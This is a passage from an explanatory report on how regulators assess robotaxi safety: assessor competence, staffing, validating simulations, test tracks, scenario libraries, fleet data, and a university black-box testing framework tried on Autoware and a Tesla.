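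Authorities that rely more on audits may need fewer machine-learning specialists, but they would still need auditors who understand machine learning. The Dutch proposal to examine a company's AI processes could reduce the number of specialists required because, according to GlobalAutoRegs, it would make AI tests specific to each product unnecessary. Auditors are easier to find than machine-learning engineers, and an audit may catch a careless company sooner than a track test would. But a company's written procedure might allow recordings of the same street, made a minute apart, to go into both the training data and the test data. An auditor without machine-learning knowledge would confirm that the company follows the procedure, and would not see that it makes the test results look better than they are.

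### What the law requires of assessors

Under Article 2 of the 1958 Agreement, a treaty published by the United Nations, a country grants an approval "provided that it has the technical competence" and is satisfied with the manufacturer's arrangements for building every unit to the approved design. Otherwise it must refuse, so an authority that cannot judge a robotaxi is supposed to turn the application away. However, the article sets no measure of competence, and an authority short of expertise may not realise what it is missing.

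Paragraph 17 of Regulation No. 185 covers the competencies of approval authorities. In January 2026, the United Kingdom's representative said in reply to a Swiss question that the UK understands this paragraph to apply only to the authority that grants an approval, according to a session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs.

Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, is more specific. Its formula for vehicles that cut in covers only some situations. For the rest, according to the text in the legal database Lexploria, the manufacturer must show in an Annex 4 assessment that the system limits risk at least as well as a competent and careful driver could. Assessors under that annex must be competent in ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety, and ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended function, and must be able to link these to cybersecurity. They can demonstrate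 this with qualifications or equivalent training records.

Regulation No. 157 refers explicitly to ISO 26262 but does not make it mandatory, according to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International. Assessors therefore have to know the standard, even though manufacturers are free not to follow it. Most of the industry treats it as best practice, so an assessor who knows it can recognise when a manufacturer has departed from it and ask why.

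Fixed qualifications are easy to check and give authorities in different countries the same minimum standard, but they go out of date quickly. The list in Regulation No. 157 includes neither machine learning nor statistics, so an assessor could meet it and still accept the claim about the 3,000 pedestrians. Training records show only that an assessor attended a course, so they can be complete even if the assessor lacks the necessary skills.

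Draft guidance for Regulation No. 185, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have the manufacturer show why the competence of its own simulation staff justifies confidence in the results, without prescribing qualifications, role profiles or criteria for assessing individuals. The manufacturer could point to defined responsibilities, training, supervision, records of experience or accreditations. This flexibility suits a field in which some of the best engineers have unusual careers, but it also means the authority would have to judge whether the simulation team is good enough.

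Governments have not yet agreed on the qualifications that approval authorities and technical services need for virtual testing. They are considering simulation as an optional substitute for physical tests across the UN rules, and feedback from a recent workshop, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists these qualification requirements among the outstanding issues. Participants suggested meeting again in January.

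EU type-approval law sets different standards for appointing technical services, depending on the work they do. A laboratory that carries out tests must meet ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration. Staff who use professional judgement to decide whether a vehicle conforms must also meet ISO/IEC 17020, which covers inspection. Audits of management systems fall under ISO/IEC 17021. An applicant for appointment submits the CVs of its managers and the people in charge of testing, and a joint assessment team visits its premises and watches it work at other selected sites.

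These checks thoroughly cover whether a laboratory is well run. Under the rules, however, a technical service that uses virtual methods need only show that it can work in a computer-aided environment. A laboratory could meet that condition by showing that it can operate the software, without showing that it can tell when a simulation is misleading. The rules also require the appointing authority to review whether it itself has the competence and experts to assess the laboratory. An authority with no machine-learning knowledge would struggle to tell whether a technical service had any.

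A more direct test of competence would be to give assessors a safety case with known errors in it and count how many they find. Testing laboratories already do something similar when they measure identical samples and compare results. Authorities could write a safety case for a fictional robotaxi, plant ten flaws in it and send it to every team that assesses automated vehicles. No manufacturer would have to reveal anything. A team that missed most of the flaws would learn more about its weaknesses than it could from a certificate. Assessors might learn to spot the kinds of flaws that exercise writers tend to plant, so the file would have to change each time.

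### How many people are enough

The number of specialists an authority needs depends more on the range of skills required than on the number of applications. Suppose an assessment takes 20 weeks of work from each of eight specialists, and each has 40 weeks available a year. The team could handle two applications a year. An authority that receives one application every two years would still need all eight, but would have assessment work for them only a quarter of the time.

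Vehicles also need staff time after approval. If each fleet takes up five weeks of every specialist's year, for software updates and reports of safety events, eight fleets would leave the team no time for new applications. Brake approvals also need follow-up, such as the factory reviews every three years, but a brake's behaviour doesn't normally change between reviews. An authority that hires only for the first wave of applications will probably be short of staff a few years later, when it has the most vehicles to monitor.

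Approval authorities can process applications in large numbers, which is useful for headlamps and tyres, but this does not show how many of them could examine a safety case in detail. The countries in the 1958 Agreement exchange approval documents through a database called DETA, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that 23 authorities have uploaded about 153,300 approvals to it, an average of nearly 6,700 each. None of these can be an approval under Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force.

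In the United States, NHTSA reduced its staff in 2025, and its work on automation has grown since. In September 2026, the US Department of Transportation promised the first federal safety standards for the competency of automated vehicles in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. The agency's planned voluntary guidance has 15 possible chapters, on subjects from work zones to remote assistance. Although NHTSA doesn't assess vehicles before sale, it needs much the same expertise as an approval authority to write a standard that measures driving competence, and to determine after a crash whether a vehicle's software was defective. An agency with few specialists has to delay some of this work.

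European experts are busy in a different way, because the people who understand the new rules are also writing them. The United Kingdom wrote or co-wrote at least five papers for the October 2026 drafting session in Sydney, one of them with its Vehicle Certification Agency, according to GlobalAutoRegs's list. The implementation workshop and a meeting on AI in vehicles followed later that month. This work is worthwhile if it produces clearer rules, but the first applications under Regulation No. 185 could arrive early in 2027, and some of the same people will presumably have to assess them.

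### Ways to close the gap

The obvious remedy is to pay specialists more. Governments object that they cannot match robotaxi companies' salaries, and that paying a machine-learning engineer far more than an experienced brake engineer causes resentment in a small office. The salary gap matters less than it seems, because an authority needs only perhaps eight such specialists. An authority can also offer them the chance to examine several competitors' designs, which no company can. But that experience makes assessors attractive to the same companies, so higher pay would have to keep them as well as recruit them.

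Fees could cover the cost. In the example above, one application takes 160 weeks of specialist work, which would cost €640,000 at an assumed €4,000 a week. The EU has admitted fully automated vehicles since 2022 under its small-series scheme, which allows up to 1,500 registrations of a type per year. Spread over 1,500 robotaxis, the fee would be about €430 per vehicle, which is small compared with the price of the sensors. A small company planning a trial with 20 vehicles would have much more difficulty paying the same fee, which would come to €32,000 per vehicle.

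The more serious objection to fees is that authorities could end up competing for applicants. A manufacturer can choose where to apply, so an authority that spends 160 weeks on an application could lose business to one that spends 40 and charges a quarter as much. Governments could agree on a minimum fee, or pay assessors from a levy on all new vehicles so that no authority's budget depends on attracting applicants. A levy seems better because it would also fund monitoring after approval, when a manufacturer has less reason to pay because it already has its certificate.

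Secondments bring in expertise faster than recruitment does. An engineer on loan from a carmaker would know how safety cases are written in practice and where they are usually weak. But that engineer might also have to judge a competitor's or a former colleague's work, and then return to the carmaker with what they had learned. Authorities can avoid most of this problem by borrowing staff from universities, aviation and rail regulators, or other parts of government. Britain, for example, has drawn on the agency that runs its driving tests. People from outside the industry take longer to become useful because they have to learn how vehicles are developed. Authorities could also second their own staff elsewhere for a few months, for instance to a university simulation laboratory.

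Shared pools of experts make most sense for small authorities. Four countries that each receive one application every two years could together keep one team of eight fully occupied, whereas four separate teams would need 32 people. The EU already shares expertise in writing guidance. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's scientific service, published guidance on defining the ODD and on the tests that authorities conduct themselves, drafted with experts from an EU working group on automated and connected vehicles. It had earlier published an interpretation document in 2024 and an addendum on safety management systems and remote management in early 2025. Such guidance lets an authority with one specialist benefit from the experience of others, though someone still has to use it to assess each application.

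When a pool assesses real applications, the authority that issues the certificate remains responsible for a verdict that its own staff may be unable to check, and people in several countries can see the manufacturer's file. Each authority would therefore need at least one person who could question the pool's conclusions, and the manufacturer would need to know exactly who had access.

Authorities can also share their assessment methods without sharing the design. Cybersecurity approvals under UN Regulation No. 155 partly work this way. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an authority uploads information to DETA at least 14 days before it grants a first approval, and other authorities have 14 days to comment. The authority repeats the process whenever it changes its assessment methods or criteria. Under a similar arrangement for automated driving, an authority without a statistician could learn from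 one with a good statistician before approving a vehicle on evidence from only 30 pedestrians.

If each reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of spotting a given flaw, adding a second reviewer who works independently raises the chance of finding it to 84 per cent. The gain is smaller if both took the same course and use the same checklist, because they will tend to overlook the same things. A pool of reviewers should therefore include people with different training, even though a uniform team would be easier to manage.

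Once an authority has worked through a difficult question, it can save others the effort by publishing the answer. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes how authorities can do this through acceptable means of compliance, which are non-binding guidelines on how a manufacturer can show that it meets a rule. A manufacturer may propose another method if it demonstrates an equivalent level of safety. The authority judges each proposal individually and, if it agrees, may add the method to its list of acceptable means. For example, if an authority published an accepted way of counting simulated pedestrians, later assessors would not have to work one out again. Companies may object to publication if the method reveals how they develop their systems. Publishing a flawed method would also spread the flaw, so an authority should be willing to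 withdraw a method when somebody finds a fault in it.

Outside laboratories can supply whole teams, and a large technical service that works for several authorities may see more automated vehicles in a year than any one of those authorities. The authority still has to choose the laboratory, decide what to ask of it and understand its report, even without the usual concern that the laboratory has a commercial interest in keeping the manufacturer's business. If the laboratory writes that 3,000 encounters support the detection claim, somebody at the authority has to ask how many pedestrians those encounters involved. An authority can reasonably contract out track tests, simulation runs and much of the detailed analysis, provided it keeps a few people of its own who can read the whole safety case and send back an inadequate report.

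## Simulation, test tracks and scenario libraries

The main tools for checking a claim in the robotaxi company's safety case are simulators, test tracks, libraries of traffic scenarios, and software for analysing data from vehicles on the road. The company already has most of these because it needed them to develop the vehicle. An authority without its own tools has to accept the company's results or use the company's equipment.

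### What a simulation toolchain contains

A simulation toolchain is a set of linked computer models that represent the vehicle and its surroundings. The road model describes the street's layout and how slippery the surface is, and the traffic model simulates how other road users move. The sensor model calculates what the robotaxi's cameras and radar would detect. The vehicle model calculates how the robotaxi moves when the software brakes or steers.

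In the scenario of the van that cuts in, the traffic model moves the van a few centimetres, and the sensor model produces the matching camera image and radar echoes. The company's driving software uses these to decide whether to brake. The vehicle model then updates the robotaxi's speed and position, and the cycle repeats, perhaps 100 times per simulated second. This is closed-loop testing, in which the simulated traffic can react to the robotaxi. In open-loop testing, the software receives a recording of real traffic, which does not change in response to the software's decisions. The recording is more realistic, but if the robotaxi brakes earlier than the recording car did, the rest of the recording no longer matches what the robotaxi's sensors would detect.

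Developers can run the driving software on ordinary computers, on the vehicle's control unit, or in a complete car that receives signals from virtual traffic. Ordinary computers are cheap and can run thousands of scenarios at once, but tests on them may miss a delay that occurs only on the vehicle's hardware.

A laboratory can buy a general-purpose simulator, but to test a company's robotaxi it would also need the company's driving software and accurate models of the vehicle's sensors, which the company wants to keep secret. The company therefore usually runs the simulations, and the authority reads the results. The authority has to trust that the company simulated the software it intends to sell and reported the runs that went badly.

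The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 requires the company to store every version of the toolchain that produced data for certification and to trace each result to the version that produced it. The company must also be able to repeat a run exactly, even if the models contain random elements. An assessor could therefore visit the company, pick 20 results from the log and ask the company to repeat those runs. This would expose altered results, but not runs left out of the log.

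### Deciding whether a simulation counts as evidence

A credibility assessment determines the conditions in which an authority can rely on a simulator, which might be accurate on dry roads but misleading in rain. According to Connected Automated Driving, the UN rules also require manufacturers to demonstrate the credibility of track and road tests. The EU rule sets out the procedure for simulation in the most detail.

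The company first states the intended use of its simulation. A claim about detecting pedestrians at night requires an accurate camera model, while a claim about staying in lane on a bend depends more on the tyre model. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a June 2026 proposal to amend the UN texts would have required manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and limitations. Under the EU rule, the company also considers how much a wrong result could affect safety. Some models then need a full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides about the rest.

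Next, the company verifies the software by looking for programming mistakes and estimating rounding errors. It also changes each input slightly to see which affect the result most. If a small change in tyre grip alters the stopping distance far more than a small change in the car's mass, the company should measure grip more carefully.

The company then validates the simulator against physical tests. It chooses what to compare, such as the detection rate or when braking begins, and sets an error limit that it must justify. The EU rule gives no numerical limit. The authority must review the documents and may run its own physical tests.

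An assessor who compares only stopping distances can miss errors in a simulator, because two errors can cancel out. Suppose the simulated robotaxi starts braking after 0.2 seconds and slows at 6 metres per second squared, while the real one takes 0.5 seconds and slows at 8. From 50 km/h, both stop in about 19 metres, so the simulator looks accurate. From 30 km/h, the simulated vehicle stops in 7.5 metres and the real one in 8.5. If the assessor had also compared when braking began, the 50 km/h test would have revealed the problem.

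Even a validated simulator has some uncertainty from its input data, settings and the simplifications in its models. The company estimates how far these could shift the result and adds a safety margin.

The manufacturer also documents the training of the people who validate and use the simulator, and shows how it applies ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, or something similar. The authority "may not substitute its judgment" for the manufacturer's on whether these people are expert enough. This stops an authority from rejecting sound work because an engineer lacks a particular degree, but it also means that an assessor who thinks the team lacks expertise has to prove it from errors in the results.

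The company puts all of this in a "simulation handbook", which it delivers with the matching release of the simulation and the data the simulation produced. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) has about 30 pages of guidance on credibility assessment, and following it is one acceptable means of compliance.

### A worked example with braking distances

Suppose the company wants to use its simulator to show that the robotaxi stops for pedestrians from 50 km/h. It commits in advance to an error limit of 5 per cent. It then takes the real vehicle to a track for five runs on a dry surface and five on a wet one. Each distance starts where a pedestrian dummy comes into view and ends where the vehicle stops. The error is

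|simulated distance − measured distance| / measured distance

| Surface | Simulated distance | Measured distance (average of five runs) | Error | Within 5 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 16.6 m | 17.2 m | 0.6 m (3.5%) | Yes |
| Wet | 20.3 m | 21.9 m | 1.6 m (7.3%) | No |

The dry results count as evidence, but the company must allow for the error. The simulated distance of 16.6 metres is 0.6 metres too short, and the five measured distances have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 0.2 metres. Adding the error and twice the standard deviation to the simulated distance gives 16.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 17.6 metres. If a pedestrian appears 17 metres ahead, the company shouldn't record a pass, even though the simulated robotaxi stops with 40 centimetres to spare. It can record a pass if the pedestrian appears 18 metres ahead. A cautious assessor might want a wider margin, since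 five runs are not many.

The simulator's wet-road results don't count, because if a pedestrian appeared 21 metres ahead, the simulated robotaxi would stop in time but the real one would hit the pedestrian at about 11 km/h. The company can either test its wet-road claims on the track or correct the simulator's tyre grip and repeat the comparison with new track runs. If it adjusts the grip until the simulator matches the original five runs, those runs can't also be used to check the simulator's accuracy.

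With an error limit of 10 per cent, both surfaces would have passed. Whether that limit is reasonable depends on the claim. An error of 1.6 metres is harmless if the robotaxi normally stops 10 metres short of the pedestrian, but not if it stops 1 metre short. An authority that can't run its own comparison should at least ask how the company chose its limit and whether it did so before seeing the results.

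### What test tracks add

Track tests use the real vehicle, with its own sensors and brakes. EU approval cannot rest on simulation alone, so the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, omitting any outside the vehicle's operational design domain. In the track tests, a pedestrian dummy crosses at 5 km/h, a cyclist dummy crosses at 15 km/h, and a car ahead brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. The vehicle must also not brake sharply for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. Tests of how the vehicle handles junctions, roundabouts and national traffic rules take place on public roads.

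The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target position and road curvature, and records them so that others can repeat the test. For tests in which another vehicle cuts in, the authority has to include some cases where a collision is unavoidable, which can show how much the robotaxi slows down before impact.

Track testing is slow and expensive. If a track with its crew and equipment costs €10,000 a day and allows 40 usable runs, each run costs €250. At that rate, the million versions of the van scenario would take 68 years and cost €250 million. An authority can therefore use the track only for a small sample, such as runs that check a simulator or test cases an assessor finds suspicious.

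It is also hard to repeat a run exactly. A robot can drive the van along the same path every time, but testers cannot control the sun, and the robotaxi's own behaviour may vary. Japan's concern about reproducing the behaviour of end-to-end systems applies here. If the vehicle brakes late in one run out of ten, the tester should investigate that run even if nobody can reproduce it.

Some situations are too dangerous to stage with people, such as a child who turns back halfway across the road, so testers use dummies. These must resemble real road users in every way that matters to the sensors. Some EU tests with motorcycle targets apply only if standard targets suitable for a safe test are available. A company can train its system to recognise the standard dummies, so good results with them may overstate how well the system detects people.

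A robotaxi that relies on a detailed city map may be unable to drive on a test track that isn't on the map. The EU rule lets the manufacturer modify the system for testing, for example by adding map data, if it ensures and documents that the change doesn't affect the results. The authority can compare software identification numbers, but the manufacturer defines those numbers, so the authority still has to trust that nothing else changed.

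Testing a real car in virtual traffic avoids some of the danger. In a report to Congress, NHTSA lists research on validating these augmented-reality tests. A virtual child can run in front of a real car without risk to anyone, but if the computer sends data about the child directly to the driving software, the test doesn't show whether the cameras would have seen a real child.

An authority can hire a test track or witness tests at the manufacturer's own. The testing alliance IAMTS aims to maintain a global directory of physical and virtual test facilities with audited capabilities, according to IAMTS and CITA's *Assuring Regulatory Compliance of Connected and Automated Vehicles during their Operational Lifetime* (2023). At the manufacturer's track, the authority should bring its own measuring equipment. Otherwise it relies on the company's instruments for measurements such as stopping distances,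 and has confirmed only that a test took place.

### The dispute over replacing physical tests

Physical tests are slow and expensive, so governments have started to let simulation replace some of them in rules for ordinary vehicles. The first dispute was over UN Regulation No. 152, which covers automatic emergency braking in cars. In 2023, France and OICA, the carmakers' association, commented on a proposal to allow simulation under the regulation, and France invited the other experts to a workshop, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2023). Governments later adopted an amendment that permits simulation as an alternative to physical tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2024). In June 2025, the World Forum's working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, backed a similar change for lorries and buses.

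Governments then had to decide whether to keep writing separate provisions for each Regulation. In November 2025, France proposed a general guideline on virtual testing for approvals, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025). At a workshop in May 2026 with up to 55 participants, most wanted to base the common text on the new automated-driving rules rather than on the emergency-braking Regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). Participants also concluded that simulation should remain an alternative to physical tests.

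Participants are now discussing two approaches, a proposal from the United Kingdom and the European Commission based on Regulation No. 185 and what OICA calls a multi-layer approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they still disagree on or have yet to decide definitions, levels of credibility, uncertainties, safety margins, and the qualifications authorities and technical services should have. They suggested forming a small working group, and the World Forum expects a new status report at its next session.

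Replacing a physical test with simulation is easiest to justify when a rule describes a fixed test. A carmaker could brake one version of a car on the track, show that its simulator gives the same result, and then simulate the versions with other wheels or a heavier battery. The authority can check any of the simulated results by asking for the real car. A robotaxi company uses simulation mostly for situations that nobody can stage, so there is often no physical result for comparison. Requiring more evidence makes sense in that case, but a framework written for robotaxis may be excessive for a tyre. Participants still had to agree on how the common text should apply to components.

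The qualifications an authority's staff need should depend on how much of the decision rests on the simulation. If the authority also witnesses the physical test, it needs someone who can understand a validation report. If it accepts a simulation instead of the test, it needs someone who can design the comparison runs and calculate the uncertainty. To check that ability, governments could adapt the exercise with planted flaws. They could give each laboratory a braking simulator with the tyre grip set 10 per cent too high and a day on a test track, then see whether the laboratory finds the fault.

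Small authorities may object that such an exam would exclude them. They could continue to require physical tests if the final text allows them to refuse simulated ones, but they might lose applicants as a result.

### How scenario libraries work

Simulators and tracks both need scenarios. A scenario library is a searchable collection of them, usually built from recordings of real traffic. A car with cameras and radar drives for months, and software searches the recordings for events such as a vehicle crossing the lane marking ahead. For each event, it extracts the speeds, the gap between the vehicles and how long the manoeuvre took, which reduces 20 seconds of traffic to a short list of numbers.

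Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a van cuts in from the right". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 40 metres. A concrete scenario has exact values, such as a gap of 15 metres with the van at 30 km/h, and is ready to run. Engineers create variations by drawing values from the ranges, either in proportion to how often the values occur in traffic or with extra weight on difficult cases.

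The Dutch research organisation TNO (2024) describes StreetWise, a scenario database it uses to generate tests from real-world scenarios. Recordings contain few rare events, so libraries can also draw on accident reports and situations that experts think of. DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), a French transport ministry document, examines what lists of functional scenarios contribute to a safety demonstration.

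Other libraries include ADScene, which industry developed, and Safety Pool, which has a public and a restricted section. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, a Safety Pool representative said that organisations earn credits by contributing scenarios and use them to get others from the restricted section. They cannot buy access with money. This gives companies a reason to share, but an authority that records no traffic would have little to trade. The restricted scenarios are also unsuitable as a secret test, because companies can get them by contributing their own.

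Tuning to published scenarios can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a company adjusts its software until its robotaxi passes all 500 cut-ins in a published library, but the robotaxi still fails in 5 per cent of similar cut-ins outside the library. Rerunning the library would show no failures. If the authority instead drew 60 new cut-ins at random, the robotaxi would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.95^60) of passing them all.

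The authority can prepare scenarios in advance and keep them secret, or generate new ones at random on the day of the test. The prepared scenarios can include unusual situations designed by experts, but each one stays secret only until its first use. Random generation provides a constant supply, though one company may get easier scenarios than another. To reduce this difference, the authority can group the possible scenarios by difficulty and draw the same number from each group. It can also keep the seed, the number from which the computer generated the draw, so that another authority can recreate the test later.

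If the scenarios have to run on the company's own simulator, its engineers will see them. The authority should therefore have the company freeze the software version before the company receives the scenarios, and should watch the whole batch run. An authority with no scenarios of its own has to trust the company's selection, and may never find out that it leaves out a common local situation, such as passengers stepping off a tram into the road.

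### From a UN catalogue to an exchange of information

Governments first considered a common catalogue. GRVA held a workshop on one in May 2024, according to meeting documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Germany's representative had earlier warned that a database would be hard to set up and suggested building on DETA, the database of approval documents.

By November 2025, the discussion had shifted to a tool for sharing information that could help people create scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Scenario-based assessments*. Supporters included the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Japan had no concerns about the content but questioned the structure, and the United States suggested moving the work into the group drafting the automated-driving rules.

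A task force on the Exchange of Scenario-Relevant Information (ESRI) holds its first meeting on 17 December 2026. Its proposed terms of reference, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ESRI*, give it two years to develop procedures for structuring and sharing information. They do not allow it to propose a regulatory database or catalogue, scenarios for use in regulations, or requirements for using scenarios.

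The task force can still do useful work within these limits. An earlier version of the plan, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Exchange of Scenario-Relevant Information*, covers lessons from performance analyses and incident investigations. If investigators in one country found that a robotaxi had misread a temporary traffic light, authorities elsewhere could write their own tests for it. Without a common list of tests, companies have less to tune their systems to, but authorities' tests of the same robotaxi may differ widely.

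A UN database may still be created through DETA. On 13 November 2026, the group responsible for DETA discussed adding a scenario database for automated driving to the system, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If manufacturers had no access to the database, authorities could use it to share scenarios they wanted to keep from them.

### Analysing data from vehicles in service

Once the robotaxis are on the road, the company holds the data and sends reports to the authority. Under the EU rule, the manufacturer must notify authorities of critical events without delay. It has a month to report certain other problems it needs to fix, such as a vehicle operating outside its ODD or failing to stop safely when necessary. A yearly report covers a longer list, usually as totals per hour or per kilometre. Ciuffo and colleagues provide templates for the one-month and yearly reports.

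An overall rate can fall while a problem grows in one area. Suppose the fleet drives 1 million kilometres in the city centre in its first year and has 200 emergency manoeuvres, or 2 per 10,000 kilometres. In its second year, after approval for a wider area, it has 300 over the same distance in the centre and 100 over 2 million kilometres in quiet suburbs. The overall rate falls to 1.3 per 10,000 kilometres, although the rate in the centre has risen by 50 per cent, to 3 per 10,000.

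To find this, an analyst needs a record of each event and its location. The EU rule lets authorities request the data behind a report in an agreed file format, and the manufacturer should tell the authority that granted the approval about any processing it did beforehand. This matters because the manufacturer's software determines what counts as an event. If it flags only braking above 6 metres per second squared, the file won't show that a robotaxi repeatedly brakes at 5 for shadows.

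The authority also needs a secure database, software that can replay an event from the recorded signals, and a way to match events with weather and police records. People cannot review every event. If each of 1,500 robotaxis flags one event a day and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews would take 250 hours a day, or the work of about 31 people. Software has to select the events worth a closer look, and analysts should also review a random sample of the rest to find important events the software missed.

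An authority that can afford only one analyst should begin with the company's rules for selecting events. The analyst could ask for a week of unfiltered data from ten vehicles, apply the rules to it, and see which events they exclude.

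## How much of the design an evaluator needs to see

A tester who watches a robotaxi brake on a track learns less about how it works than an analyst who studies a week of unfiltered fleet data, and the analyst learns less than an engineer who can run its software. Companies give up more secrecy as evaluators see more, so an authority should know what it gains from each kind of access.

### Five levels of access

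The table lists five levels of access to the robotaxi. For each level, it gives an example of a fault that an evaluator could find and one that would stay hidden.

| What the evaluator sees | A fault this exposes | A fault that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | The robotaxi hits a van that cuts in 15 metres ahead | The robotaxi stops for a pedestrian dummy only because the dummy turns its head |
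| The company's test results | The system misses a cyclist in 1 of every 2,000 simulated runs in rain | The system can't handle a lane closed by roadworks, which the company never tested |
| Design documents and safety case | The software that predicts other cars' movements ignores traffic lights | A programming error makes the software depart from its design |
| Logs and internal signals | The system lost track of a pedestrian for a second, but the pedestrian happened to wait | The system has a weakness in a situation that the fleet has not met yet |
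| Models, code and weights | An update changed the braking code, although the company described it as a map update | Condensation forms inside a camera on cold mornings |

The example of the dummy's head comes from track tests in France, described in *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues, 2022), in which a dummy turned its head towards the car before crossing. The car used the head turn as a signal to start braking sooner. That is a sensible design, but a tester who saw only the braking couldn't tell whether the car would have stopped as early for somebody looking at a phone. The tester could check by repeating the run with the dummy's head still, but might not think to do so without having read the design documents.

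An evaluator with complete access to the software still needs to test the car by driving it, as the fogged camera example shows. Some researchers argue that an evaluator can learn a great deal from the car's driving alone.

### The case for testing behaviour alone

In black-box testing, the evaluator judges a system by its behaviour without knowing how it works inside, so the company does not have to disclose its design. Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan give further reasons for this approach in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026). An outside tester can apply the same test to every design, which makes the result fairer and more objective. Systems built on deep learning are also hard to interpret, so inspecting them may explain little. The researchers also cite a finding that over 90 per cent of automated-vehicle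 crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If so, a tester who covers ordinary driving well should find many of the faults that matter.

Their framework has two parts. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a human driving test and covers skills such as following another car or yielding to a pedestrian. The Driving Intelligence Test estimates how often the vehicle would crash in normal traffic.

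To build the competency test for responding to a car that cuts in, the researchers took 11,701 cut-ins from recordings of real traffic. They varied the gap and the speed difference between the cars, and calculated how hard the tested vehicle would have to brake in each case. They dropped the trivial and impossible cases, then sampled the rest, taking more of the high-risk ones. The vehicle attempts each case three times, because its software may not behave the same way twice. It fails the competency if it collides even once.

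A vehicle that passes every case receives a certificate with a confidence level, which the researchers set at 95 per cent in their trial. This figure assumes that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. In the cut-in example, the researchers set the chance of a hidden failure close to a passed case at zero. But the cut-in test varies only gaps and speeds, so it can miss failures caused by other conditions, such as low sun. The 95 per cent therefore describes how thoroughly the test covers gaps and speeds, not the probability that the vehicle will handle the next cut-in.

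### Estimating a crash rate with hostile traffic

In the Driving Intelligence Test, the vehicle drives whole trips through a simulated town. At every step, each simulated human driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. The researchers adjusted the frequency of these mistakes until the mix of crashes resembled real records. Their simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. This match is close, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be because the researchers had tuned the simulation to crash statistics.

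At three crashes per million miles, the simulator would produce one crash every 333,000 miles. The researchers speed this up with importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more common and then corrects for having done so. At each moment, the simulator works out which nearby vehicle could most plausibly cause a crash, and makes that vehicle more likely to do something dangerous. The other vehicles drive normally. The estimated crash rate per trip is

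(1/*n*) × Σ *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

where *n* is the number of trips and the sum covers the trips that end in a crash. *P*(*x*) is the probability of that trip's events in normal traffic, and *q*(*x*) is their probability in the hostile simulation.

Suppose a van cuts in dangerously on 1 trip in 10,000, and the robotaxi crashes in a fifth of those cases. The true rate is then one crash in 50,000 trips, which is how long a tester using normal traffic would wait, on average, to see one. In the hostile simulation, the van cuts in dangerously on 1 trip in 10, which is 1,000 times as often, so each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. After 1,000 trips the tester has seen about 20 crashes, and the estimated rate is 20 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or one in 50,000.

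The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average, but only for the simulated traffic. It applies to real traffic only to the extent that the simulation is credible. The simulator also identifies dangerous events using a model of a human driver in place of the tested vehicle, since the tester doesn't know how that vehicle works. The simulation therefore concentrates on situations that are hard for people. If a robotaxi fails at something that people find easy, those failures remain rare in the simulation, and a short test will probably miss them.

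### What the trial found

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tried the framework on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They limited it to city streets with a 30 mph speed limit, in daytime and dry weather.

The competency test covered 14 skills and 783 cases. Autoware passed six skills, including responding to a cut-in and stopping at traffic lights. It crashed 79 per cent of the time when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, and 71 per cent of the time when an oncoming car strayed into its lane. The researchers also graded how cautiously it drove, which revealed problems even in skills it had passed. Autoware avoided every car that cut in but overreacted in 81 per cent of cases, which on a real road could cause the car behind to hit it.

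For the crash estimate, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town, using 936 hours of computing. It crashed an estimated 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. With a system this weak, ordinary simulation would also have produced a crash about every 330 miles. The trial shows that the method finds faults, but a vehicle about as safe as a human driver would be a better test of the method's speed.

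Some of those faults would have been hard to find any other way. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck if another car edged in at a particular angle. The researchers reported this to the developers, who fixed it. A tester would be unlikely to think of writing a scenario for that situation, and a reader of the design documents would miss this kind of programming error.

Another fault is better evidence for examining the design. Autoware stopped at a green light because it predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red light. The module that predicts other cars' movements did not account for traffic lights. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation, so an evaluator could have found it in an afternoon of reading. A tester who saw only the car's behaviour would have to guess why it stopped.

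The researchers also bypassed the cameras by giving Autoware the exact position of every object, so the crash rate reflects its decisions but not its ability to detect objects. This requires access to the software, which a company with a closed system might refuse to provide.

The team's track tests of a Tesla Model 3 were closer to black-box testing. The researchers attached only a satellite positioning receiver to the car and sent it no data. Running version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, the car passed five cases with a dummy car turning left and five with a dummy child crossing the street. The researchers intended this only as a demonstration, but it shows that an outsider can test a commercial vehicle without the manufacturer's data.

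### Why failure-free miles prove so little

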